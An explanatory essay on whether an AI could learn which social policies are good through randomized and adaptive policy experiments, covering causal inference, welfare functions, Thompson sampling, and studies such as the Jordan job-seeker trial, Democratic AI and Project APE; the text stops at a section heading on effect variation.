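# Can an AI learn which social arrangements are good by running policy experiments?

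## What would it mean for an AI to learn what is good from policy experiments?

In a policy experiment, a government applies a rule or programme to some people but not others, and compares what happens to the two groups. Governments have run such experiments on job training, schooling, health insurance and cash benefits. An AI system could run many more and treat the results as evidence about which social arrangements are good. A social arrangement here is any rule, programme or institution that shapes how people live together, from a school's hiring rule to a system of property.

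Suppose a government asks an AI for advice on payments to low-income households, and the AI proposes two rules. Under the flat rule, every household on the programme gets the same monthly sum. Under the work rule, each household gets a smaller sum plus a bonus for each month in which an adult holds a job. The AI randomly assigns 100 of 200 districts to the work rule and the other 100 to the flat rule. A year later, the average income of households on the programme is $17,000 in the work-rule districts and $16,000 in the flat-rule districts, and the AI recommends the work rule for the whole country.

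The procedure is a loop of five steps:

1. The AI chooses the policies to compare.
2. It assigns them to people or places by chance.
3. It measures outcomes, such as income, test scores or votes.
4. It scores the outcomes, turning many measurements into one number per policy.
5. It chooses again, keeping what scored well and replacing what did not.

Step 2 makes this a randomized controlled trial (a trial, for short), an experiment in which chance decides who gets a policy, so that the groups differ systematically only in the policy. Statisticians understand steps 2 and 3 well, but the question of what is good doesn't arise until step 4.

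### How a trial measures an effect

Each district has two potential outcomes for the year, which are the average income it would have under the work rule, $Y(1)$, and the average income it would have under the flat rule, $Y(0)$. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) credits the formal use of potential outcomes to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The effect of the work rule on a district is the difference, $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because each district is under only one rule that year. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a name it takes from the statistician Paul Holland.

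The way round it is to give up on the single district and estimate a mean. The average treatment effect is

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all the districts in the trial. To see what the lottery contributes, suppose that districts had volunteered for the work rule instead. Places with plenty of vacancies would have been the keenest, and they would have had higher incomes anyway. Write $W=1$ for districts with the work rule and $W=0$ for the others. The gap between the two groups then splits into two parts:

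$$E[Y(1)\mid W{=}1] - E[Y(0)\mid W{=}0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid W{=}1] + \big(E[Y(0)\mid W{=}1] - E[Y(0)\mid W{=}0]\big).$$

The first part is the effect of the rule on the districts that got it. The part in the large brackets is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups if no district had tried the work rule. A lottery is unrelated to vacancies or anything else about a district, so the bias is zero on average and the first part equals the average treatment effect for all 200. We can then estimate that effect by subtracting one group's mean from the other's.

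Deaton and Cartwright point out in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that the difference in means in any one trial equals the average effect plus an error from other causes that chance spread unevenly between the groups. The error averages to zero over endlessly repeated random assignments. It can be large in a single trial, though it tends to shrink as trials get larger.

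Researchers can at least estimate how easily chance alone could produce a result. Athey and Imbens did this with data from National Supported Work, an American employment programme. The 185 people in the programme later earned about 1,790 dollars more on average than the 260 people in the control group. Athey and Imbens randomly reshuffled the labels "programme" and "control" many times, assuming the programme had not changed anyone's earnings. A gap that large appeared in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 reshuffles.

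The method estimates average effects and little else. The difference between two averages equals the average of the individual differences, but, as Deaton and Cartwright note, nothing similar holds for the median or the spread of individual effects. The AI could learn that the work rule raised incomes by 1,000 dollars on average and still not know, without further assumptions, whether it helped every district a little or helped most of them and badly hurt a few. The estimate is also specific to those 200 districts in that year, and applying it elsewhere requires a separate argument.

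This section has so far relied on an unstated assumption that the rule in one district does not affect incomes in the next. Economists call a policy's effect on people who did not receive it a spillover. If spillovers can run in any direction, each district has $2^{200}$ potential outcomes instead of two, one for every possible pattern of assignment across all the districts. Statisticians usually pair the no-spillover assumption with another, which *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) describes as there being only one version of the treatment. If some offices pay the bonus on time and others lose the paperwork, "the work rule" refers to several policies.

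Spillovers can make a trial's results badly misleading. For example, a town has 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies, and half of the job seekers would find work without any programme. The town coaches 100 of them. Sixty of the coached people get jobs, and so do 40 of the others. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated gain of 20 percentage points, but the total number of people who find work is still 100.

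Something like this seems to have happened in France. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, ran two lotteries. The first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible young job seekers to be offered placement help: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The second picked the individuals. After eight months, unemployed people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those left out. Because the shares varied, the researchers could also check how people without help fared in areas where many of their competitors had it. The gains appear to have come partly at the expense of those without help, especially in weak labour markets. The gains also faded, and the programme had very little net benefit. A single lottery among individuals would not have revealed this.

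Spillovers can also be beneficial. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial across 653 Kenyan villages in which more than 10,500 poor households each received about 1,000 dollars. Households and firms that received nothing also gained substantially, with minimal inflation. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours would have understated the programme's benefits, because the neighbours gained too. Researchers usually address this problem by assigning whole classrooms, villages or districts, as the AI did with its welfare rules, so that most spillovers stay inside the unit. Some can still reach other units, for example when people commute across district borders.

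### From measurements to a score

The AI recommended the work rule because it scored each rule by average income. It could have looked separately at households that were poorer before the trial and those that were better off.

| | Flat rule | Work rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, poorer half | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Average income, better-off half | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Score if the average of everyone counts | 16,000 | 17,000 |
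| Score if only the poorer half counts | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Score if the average is multiplied by equality | 14,000 | 13,500 |

Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when all incomes are the same. For simplicity, the calculation gives everyone in each half that half's average income. All three scores use the same trial, districts and measurements, but the work rule wins on the first score and loses on the other two.

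Each of those scores is a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one ranking of policies. In symbols, $W = F(u_1, \dots, u_n)$, where $u_i$ is how well person $i$ fares and $F$ determines how one person's loss weighs against another's gain. The economist Abram Bergson introduced it in 1938 "to state in precise form the value judgments" behind talk of maximum welfare, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Social welfare function*. Kenneth Arrow later used the term for a slightly different function, which The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics writes as $R = G(R_1, \dots, R_n)$. Its inputs are each person's own ranking of the options, and its output is a single ranking for society. In both versions, someone has to decide how to resolve conflicts between people before the formula yields an answer. Anthony Atkinson remarked in 2001 that economists spend little time investigating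 the values beneath their analyses, in a passage that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*.

AI researchers who build loops of this kind in simulation choose the formula first. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), an AI planner sets taxes for simulated workers, and the researchers use equality times productivity as their indicator of social welfare. One rival method pushed for more equality but lost so much productivity that it scored lower, a result that depends on multiplying the two. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes programs that steer agents through games in which private and common interests conflict, then rewrites the programs based on how the agents fare. The researchers grade the result by a "fixed welfare functional" and consider two candidates for it.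 Both systems get better at raising the score, but no experimental result can change how the score is calculated.

### Two claims about what experiments can teach

A means question is about which policy best brings about a stated outcome, while a value question is about which outcomes are worth having, for whom, and how much each matters relative to the others.

*Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that free school uniforms in Kenya produced more years of education per dollar than an unconditional cash programme in Malawi. That settles which of these two programmes was the more cost-effective means of increasing schooling, but not whether another year of school is worth more to a poor family than money it can spend as it likes. If a family used the cash to mend its roof, for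 example, counting years of education would miss that benefit.

The distinction leads to two claims about the AI's loop, which need separate tests. The modest claim is that experiments answer means questions, so an AI that is given a score and runs enough trials will find the arrangements that raise it. The ambitious claim is that experiments also answer value questions, so the AI could start with a poor idea of what is good and reach a better one by experiment. The loop above serves only the modest claim, because the AI uses its results to choose policies, never to revise the scoring. For the ambitious claim to hold, trial results must also be able to justify changing the scoring in step 4. The philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that ordinary moral life already works this way, since people test their value judgments by acting on them.

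Actual policy advice tends to mix factual questions with value questions. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, researchers at Google DeepMind used an automated method with multiple AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax policies for economies that AI has disrupted to varying degrees. They favour a strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state tops up incomes that fall below a threshold. Some of these economies, including one almost without human labour, do not exist, so nobody could have run a trial in them. In a related essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies under headings that include welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, and feasibility. Feasibility is largely a factual matter, but deciding how much it should count against democratic empowerment requires a value judgement.

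### The case for optimism

Governments know little about what their policies do, so even the modest claim would be very useful if true. The National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021) found that only nine of the British government's 108 most complex and strategically significant projects had robust evaluation in 2019. Those nine accounted for 8 per cent of 432 billion pounds of spending, while projects with no evaluation arrangements accounted for 64 per cent. The Australian Treasury (2024) published similar figures from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, a think tank, which judged that 95 per cent of a sample of 20 federal programmes had no proper evaluation. It also estimated that less than 1.5 per cent of government evaluations use a randomized design.

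Intuition is a poor substitute for experiments. In the American programme Scared Straight, teenagers who had broken the law spent a day in prison to see how harsh it was. Several states funded the programme and celebrities endorsed it, but Jacobzone and colleagues report that a review of seven randomized trials found that participants were more likely to commit crimes later. People can also be wrong about effects on themselves. In his speech *The confidence interval*, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh (2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet afterwards believed that the tools had cut the time by 20 per cent. The sample is small and the tools have since improved, but the result suggests that people may misjudge a policy's effects on them.

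Britain's 2014 probation reform shows the risk of introducing a policy without testing it. According to Laura Gilbert's *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), the Ministry of Justice handed much of the probation service to 21 private companies, in a 3.7 billion pound reform, without a pilot. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost a further 467 million pounds. Because there was no control group, nobody can say how much of the rise in offences per reoffender the reform caused. A pilot would have provided a control group, but reoffending data take two years to arrive and ministers were in a hurry.

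Trials usually disappoint the people who commission them. In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected measured effect of a large social programme is zero (cited in Australian Treasury, 2025). This is discouraging for programme designers but rather encouraging for an AI's loop of running experiments and learning from them, because a cheap way of testing many ideas is valuable if most fail and nobody can predict which will work.

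There is also a case for the ambitious claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* says Dewey saw moral progress as a habit of revising value judgments in light of the consequences, for everyone, of acting on them. Women's suffrage in Switzerland is one episode that fits. In 1959 Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by about two to one, and in 1971 they accepted them by about the same margin. In between, several cantons let women vote in cantonal elections, and the rest of the country could see what happened. The cantons were not chosen at random, and much else changed in those twelve years, so this is weak evidence that seeing the results changed minds. It is also unclear what the voters learned. Some may have found that a harm they feared did not follow, which answers a question about means. Others may have come to think that women's equal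 standing was worth having whatever the consequences. The vote totals do not show how many voters were in each group.

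## How would an AI run such experiments, and what has been tried?

In the welfare example, the AI assigned each rule to 100 districts and changed nothing for a year. Even if the work rule were clearly doing better after three months, half of the districts would have spent another nine months under the other rule. An adaptive experiment shifts people towards the better-performing policies as results come in, so fewer people stay under the worse ones.

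Statisticians call the underlying problem a multi-armed bandit, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds. Testing a poor machine uses up coins that could have gone into a good one, but a gambler who settles on a favourite too early may never find the best.

### Thompson sampling

One solution is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson invented in 1933. It gives each policy to new participants in proportion to the probability that the policy is the best one. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Quinn, Caria and colleagues, 2020) lists film recommendations and online advertising among the method's current uses.

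Suppose an AI is comparing two policies for helping unemployed people. Under policy A, 12 of the first 20 people find work, and under policy B, 9 of 20 do. With so few people, the gap could easily be luck, so the AI needs to know how likely it is that A really has the higher success rate.

Call a policy's true success rate $p$. Before any results arrive, the AI treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If A's rate is $p$, the probability of 12 successes and 8 failures is proportional to $p^{12}(1-p)^{8}$. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule makes this expression the shape of the updated probabilities for $p$, known as the posterior. The curve belongs to a standard family, the Beta distributions:

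$$\text{Beta}(a,b) \;\propto\; p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A's posterior is therefore Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59, and B's is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The two curves overlap a good deal. The probability that A is better is

$$P(p_A > p_B) = \int_0^1 f_A(p)\,F_B(p)\,dp \approx 0.82,$$

where $f_A(p)$ is the height of A's curve at $p$ and $F_B(p)$ is the probability that B's rate lies below $p$.

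The algorithm can assign policies without solving the integral. For each new person, it draws one random value from A's curve and one from B's, and assigns the policy with the higher value. A's value is higher about 82 per cent of the time, so about 82 per cent of the next people get A.

Suppose 16 of the next 20 people get A and only 6 of them find work, while 3 of the 4 people on B do. The totals are now 18 of 36 for A and 12 of 24 for B, half in each case. The posteriors become Beta(19, 19) and Beta(13, 13), both symmetric around 0.5, so the probability that A is better drops to exactly 0.5 and the next people get an even lottery again. The algorithm could correct A's lucky start only because it had kept sending a few people to B.

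### Helping the participants or finding the winner

Thompson sampling is good for the people in the trial, since most of them get the policy that seems to work, but it is less good for deciding what to do afterwards, because the estimate for the other policy is based on few people. Suppose 200 people take part and about half succeed under either policy. With 100 people on each, the standard error of the estimated difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about 7 percentage points. With 164 on one policy and 36 on the other, it is about 9.

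If a government will apply the winning policy to millions of people, choosing the wrong one does far more damage than assigning some of the 200 to a worse policy. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann proposed a rule for this case. Their algorithm computes each policy's probability of being the best, as Thompson sampling does, but assigns people in proportion to that probability multiplied by the probability that the policy is not the best. If three policies have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, Thompson sampling would give them 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the next people, while Kasy and Sautmann's rule would give them about 48, 38 and 14 per cent. The runner-up gets many more people because it is still uncertain whether the leader is better. With only two policies, the products are equal and the rule splits people evenly.

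Adaptive trials can also mislead when conditions change during the trial, a problem ordinary trials avoid. Suppose two policies are equally good, and 40 per cent of job seekers find work in winter and 60 per cent in summer. In winter the algorithm splits 100 people evenly between the policies. Policy A does slightly better by luck, so in summer the algorithm assigns it to 80 of the next 100 people. Over the whole year, about 68 of the 130 people on A find work (52 per cent), compared with about 32 of the 70 on B (46 per cent). A looks better because more of its people were looking for work in summer. Comparing people only within the same season removes the gap, but an AI that pooled its results would keep finding false support for whichever policy happened to be ahead when conditions improved.

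### A trial with job seekers in Jordan

Quinn and colleagues used a modified form of Thompson sampling in Jordan, where the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, was helping Syrian refugees and local people find paid work. The trial enrolled 3,770 people, about half of them Syrian, between February and December 2019. The researchers compared no help with three kinds of help: an unconditional cash grant worth about a month's average spending, information on how to show one's skills to employers, and a psychological nudge to strengthen people's motivation to search.

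Their method, the Tempered Thompson Algorithm, reserves part of its assignments for an ordinary lottery. The chance that a person in group $x$ gets option $d$ is

$$\frac{\gamma}{k} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat p_{d}^{\,x},$$

where $k$ is the number of options, $\hat p_{d}^{\,x}$ is the current probability that $d$ is the best option for that group, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. At $\gamma = 1$ this is a conventional trial and at $\gamma = 0$ it is pure Thompson sampling. Quinn and colleagues prove that raising $\gamma$ makes the estimates more precise and worsens the expected outcomes of the participants. They set it at 0.2, so each of the four options always had at least a 5 per cent chance.

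The algorithm also looked for the best option for each kind of person. The researchers divided participants by nationality, sex, schooling and work history into 16 groups of about 236 people. An even split would put about 59 people from each group on each option. Only about 5 per cent of people had a wage job after six weeks, so about three of the 59 would have one, which is too few to rank the four options. The algorithm therefore estimated each option's success rate in a group as a weighted average of its results in that group and its results in the other groups. The weights depended on how much the groups differed and how many people each one contained.

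After six weeks, none of the three kinds of help had made a meaningful difference to employment on average. Offering each group its best option raised employment by an estimated 1 percentage point, or 20 per cent. After four months, however, the cash grant had raised refugees' employment by 3.8 percentage points, or 70 per cent, and their earnings by 65 per cent. The other two had increased employment after two months, but by the fourth month their effects were weaker and statistically insignificant. The researchers found no gains in employment or earnings among Jordanians.

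Quinn and colleagues based the algorithm's decisions on a short phone interview at six weeks, so it could not favour the grant for an effect that appeared later. An adaptive experiment needs a quick measure. Waiting four months for each result would have left the algorithm with no results to use for roughly the first four months of a ten-month intake. But the six-week interview in Jordan missed the largest effect in the trial. The researchers found that effect because they interviewed people again, and because the reserved lottery kept some people on every option regardless of the six-week results.

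### Democratic AI

In Jordan, people devised the options and the algorithm only allocated them. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI devise the policy as well. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind. They called the method Democratic AI because they trained the system to win votes.

The setting was an online investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, every player receives coins, decides how many to put into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a payout rule divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the game.

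If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back 0.4 of a coin, and the other three players share the remaining 1.2. The group gains from every contribution, but each player earns more by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what the others put in. Real players noticed this, and contributions under equal division fell over the ten rounds.

Koster and colleagues compared three payout rules from political philosophy. The table shows what each rule would pay if the richer player contributed 5 of 10 coins and the other three each contributed both of their coins. The fund would then hold 11 coins and grow to 17.6.

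| Payout rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for the share of their own money they contribute, and the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under it. The richer player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so has little reason to contribute again. With endowments this unequal, the richer players' contributions stayed flat, which left less in the fund for everyone. To be popular, a rule has to share the money in a way that people like without discouraging the player who puts in most of it.

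The researchers searched for such a rule in four stages. They began with pilot data from about 4,000 people, and trained neural networks on it to act as virtual players. Each network received the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players and predicted one player's next contribution. The virtual players also voted. In the pilots, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their endowment, so a virtual player chose rule A over rule B with probability

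$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(R_A - R_B)}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the player's total relative payouts under the two rules and $s$, which the researchers set at 1.4, determines how sharply votes respond to the difference.

Next came reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The actions here were ways of dividing the fund, and the reward was votes from the virtual players. The researchers used simulation because training on live players would have been too slow and expensive. Finally they tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data to the model of the players, and repeated the process. (An earlier project, the AI Economist, which Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe, had set taxes for a population made up wholly of artificial agents.)

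The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, since it pays people largely according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore favours people who start with little and penalises free riders, rich or poor.

To test the AI's rule, the researchers had groups of four people play ten rounds under it and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. Each group then voted on which rule to use in a final round for money. A rule that got three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance of being used, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

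| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on "rational" virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Compared with the AI's rule, they gave poorer players too little credit for generous contributions and were more reluctant to give the richer player a low payout.

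The "rational" rival was trained the same way, except that its virtual players maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. The resulting rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes and might have been expected to support it. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the poorer players. A policy that wins in simulation can thus fail in practice if the AI models people badly.

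The AI's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but its share of the vote varied with how unequal the players' endowments were. When all four players had equal endowments, it won 64.5 per cent of the votes. Under moderate inequality, with 6 or 8 coins for each poorer player, it won 54.5 per cent, which is still a reliable lead. When endowments were most unequal, it won 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie. With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, since both pay back 1.6 coins for every coin contributed. The AI's rule won there by overpaying generous players, and *Deep mechanism design* suggests that this taught people more quickly that contributing was worthwhile. The AI therefore had its clearest success when there was no inequality for players to disagree about, and it did no better than an existing rule when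 inequality was greatest.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) describes Democratic AI as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". The description seems fair, but it does little to weaken the result as a test of the loop, because an AI that ran policy experiments would be doing much the same thing. A more serious problem is that the game is very different from politics. Players spent less than half an hour on it, could earn at most £8, and received their endowments by chance. People who believe they earned their wealth might vote differently on how to share it. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present the method as a research tool for designing policies that elected representatives could consider. They also chose votes as the measure of success, which leaves open the question of what a majority vote can settle.

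### Project APE

Running a trial is slow, but an AI can also study the results of the many policies that governments have introduced without one. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, does this with AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task, write and run code, and check their own work over many steps. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched the project, which is built around Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent picks a policy question, finds public data, runs the statistics and writes a complete paper.

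The project then enters the papers in a tournament against published work from two leading economics journals. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads papers in pairs and picks the better one. Zampa collected the results for *Following the Crowd* (2026) on 13 April 2026, when 981 AI papers and 41 human ones had been in at least one match. The AI papers had an average Elo rating of 1263 and the human papers 1743. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a slightly smaller set of APE papers, reports that human papers won 82.9 per cent of head-to-head matches.

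Zampa also measured how crowded each paper's topic was by comparing its abstract with about 1.7 million others in economics. AI papers scored better on crowded topics, while human papers showed no such pattern. If the judge merely preferred familiar subjects, human papers on crowded topics should have scored better too, but with only 41 human papers the comparison is weak. If the difference holds up, it is a problem for an AI meant to discover better social arrangements, because the arrangements that nobody has tried have been studied least.

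APE evaluates policies without experimenting on anyone. To find out whether free bus travel reduces traffic, for example, an agent can compare cities that made buses free with cities that did not, but the cities with the worst traffic may have been the first to act. Choosing the cities by lottery would remove this selection bias. Without a lottery, the agent can look for accidents that resemble one, such as a benefit that starts on a person's 65th birthday and so separates people who are otherwise nearly identical. But it can't create these accidents, and it can't study a policy that no government has introduced or an outcome that nobody recorded. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, quotes the project's warning that its papers "should not be used for evidence-based policy making".

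Other results from 2026 are more favorable to AI. Serafin Grundl gave AI agents and human economists the same tasks in estimating causal effects. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that their median estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme outliers. AI reviewers ranked the human work last, behind three AI systems. APE's agents had to find a question worth asking, whereas Grundl's were given one, so the agents may be weak at choosing questions, as the title of *The Ideation Bottleneck* implies. However, the two studies also compared the agents with different humans, which could explain the different results.

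By September, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro had run a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 published economics articles (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026). The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices and developed a new extension of the analysis for 923. *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, by the economist Jason Furman, describes a system in which a person types a topic, often in a single line, and Claude does everything else. One of the system's papers examines 182 American counties that gained a first data centre between 2001 and 2024, and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices over the following six years. Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers. All of this work, like APE's, uses existing data.

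### AI agents that recruit human participants

Psychologists have gone further and let AI agents collect new data from people. Many psychology studies already run on websites where people answer questions for pay, so an agent that can write code can run such a study from start to finish.

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that designed three studies of memory and mental imagery, tested 288 people online, analysed the data and wrote the papers. The first study collected the data, and the other two used the same data to test different hypotheses. Each project took about 17 hours of processing and cost $114 to run, while payments to participants came to about $4,500. All three studies found little or no relationship between the abilities they compared. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that owns the system, concede that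 it has limitations in theoretical interpretation.

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Stanford University that comes closer to the AI's loop, because it uses the results of one experiment to design the next. Its agents study why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Most people find HTTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin produces both equally often. The agents began with four theories adapted from the psychological literature, each written as a computer program that predicts which of two sequences people will pick.

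For each experiment, an agent generated between 100 and 300 candidate questions and scored them by expected information gain, which measures how much the answers should help distinguish the competing theories. A question scores zero if every theory predicts the same answer. Thompson sampling, by contrast, tries to give participants good outcomes as it learns. The agents could pursue information alone because no participant was better or worse off for seeing one pair of coin sequences instead of another.

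The agents then built the web page, recruited 40 people through the survey platform Prolific, downloaded the answers and revised the theories. The researchers ran this process three times from the same starting point, with three experiments each time. In every run the agents found a theory that fitted the data better than the original four, though in one run the improvement was slight. The best new theory explained 83 per cent of the variation that any theory could have explained. The researchers supplied a strict template for the web page and the consent form, and Stanford's ethics board approved the experiments.

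### Which steps does AI already perform?

Algorithms have performed four of the five steps in the loop on real people. They have chosen what to test (AUTO-PSYCH's coin sequences), assigned options at random (aid in Jordan), measured the outcome (the online psychology studies) and used the results to choose again (Jordan and AUTO-PSYCH). In Democratic AI, a machine also devised a policy that people then preferred, at least in a game.

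Step 4, the scoring, is different because people decided what counted as success in every one of these experiments, such as a wage job after six weeks, a vote, or the fit between a theory and the data. Computers did the arithmetic. APE's and Furman's agents pick outcomes to study, such as electricity prices, but they stop at an estimate and never have to decide whether, for example, cheaper electricity matters more than cleaner air.

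None of these systems has carried out the whole loop on a real policy. The Jordan trial comes closest, but its algorithm was a short statistical procedure that could not suggest kinds of help beyond the three being tested. A current AI agent could easily write that algorithm, suggest new options and analyse the results, but it would need an aid agency or a government to provide the money for cash grants and enrol the recipients.

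The AI would also have to wait for results. Prystawski and colleagues collected the data for each of their experiments in 25 to 48 minutes. The Jordan algorithm needed six weeks to learn whether one person had found a job, which is long enough for AUTO-PSYCH to run more than 1,200 rounds of data collection. Faster analysis would not shorten those six weeks, so an AI that learns from policy experiments will learn more slowly about employment than about coin flips, and more slowly still about anything that takes a generation to show.

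## Does a trial's result hold in another place?

In the welfare example, the AI found that the work rule raised average household income by $1,000 across 200 districts, and recommended it for the whole country. That is good advice only if the remaining districts would respond similarly. Economists say a result has external validity if it holds in places, times or groups other than the one in which it was found.

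### What a trial's estimate describes

The economist Deaton and the philosopher Cartwright argue that a trial cannot show by itself whether its result will hold in another place. They first point out that, even within the trial, a single random assignment can leave the groups unbalanced by chance. For example, if just one of the three billion base pairs in the human genome matters for a disease, and chance puts most carriers of the harmful version in one group, the result of a drug trial can be far from the truth.

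Even a large trial estimates only the average effect on the people or places that took part. These are usually the ones that were willing or that researchers could easily reach, and are rarely a random sample of any wider population.

This matters because a policy seldom works alone. A television left on overnight can burn down a house, but only if, say, the wiring is faulty and there is something nearby to catch fire. Deaton and Cartwright call such conditions support factors. If $w_i$ stands for the support factors that person $i$ has, and $\theta(w_i)$ for the policy's effect on someone with those factors, the average treatment effect is

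$$E[\theta(w_i)].$$

A policy's average effect can differ between the people in a trial and people elsewhere. Random assignment doesn't make the two averages equal, because it only divides the people already in the trial into groups.

Randomization is popular partly because researchers can estimate a policy's effect without knowing the support factors. If every district in the welfare trial has a job centre, the comparison between the two rules is fair even if nobody noticed the job centres. But a government that wants to use the work rule in districts without job centres needs to know whether the result depended on them, and it can't learn that from the difference between the trial's two groups.

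Conditional cash transfers pay families who send their children to school or have them vaccinated. Deaton and Cartwright list the conditions these transfers need to work. Parents must want the money and not object too strongly to schooling or vaccination, a staffed school or clinic must be nearby, and the agency in charge must care about the families. Many countries meet these conditions, so it is unsurprising that the transfers have worked in many places. Of 29 estimates of their effect on school attendance, 25 were positive. But the 29 estimates ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points, so a government could be fairly confident that transfers would raise attendance and still have little idea by how much.

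A policy's repeated success is weak evidence that it will work under new conditions when nobody knows why it succeeds. Deaton and Cartwright borrow an example from Bertrand Russell, in which a chicken learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, but on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. A randomized trial on the earlier mornings would also have led her to conclude that his arrival means food. She needed to know why people keep chickens to predict that he would kill her.

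### Reweighting an effect for a new population

Researchers who know which characteristics change an effect can adjust a trial's result for a different population. They estimate the effect separately for each kind of person, then average those effects using the new population's proportions:

$$\text{ATE}_{\text{target}} = \sum_x p_{\text{target}}(x)\,\tau(x),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the average effect in the trial on people of kind $x$, and $p_{\text{target}}(x)$ is their share of the target population.

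Suppose a policy raises weekly income by 10 dollars in towns and lowers it by 5 dollars in villages. In a trial where 80 per cent of participants live in towns, the average effect is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5) = +7.$$

In a target population where 80 per cent live in villages, we should expect

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -2.$$

A government that relied on the trial's average would adopt a policy that made its people poorer.

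The adjustment makes the forecast less precise. If 1,000 people took part in the trial, the 200 villagers carry 80 per cent of the weight in the new forecast. Assuming incomes vary equally in both places, the forecast is only about as precise as one from a trial of 308 people with the target's mix of towns and villages.

It also requires two assumptions, which Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, sets out formally. One is that people of the same recorded kind respond equally, on average, inside and outside the trial:

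$$\tau_{\text{trial}}(x) = \tau_{\text{target}}(x).$$

The other is overlap, which means that the trial must include some of every kind of person in the target population.

The assumption of equal responses fails when a support factor is missing from the records. Suppose the trial's villages all had a bus to the nearest town and the target's villages have none, so the policy costs those villagers 10 dollars a week instead of 5. The true average is −6, but the formula still gives −2, and no one could detect the mistake from the trial data.

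Overlap fails when a condition never varied during the trial. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of applying a result from a time of low inflation to a time of high inflation. Everyone in the trial lived with low inflation, so the trial provides no estimate for high inflation to reweight.

### How much do effects vary?

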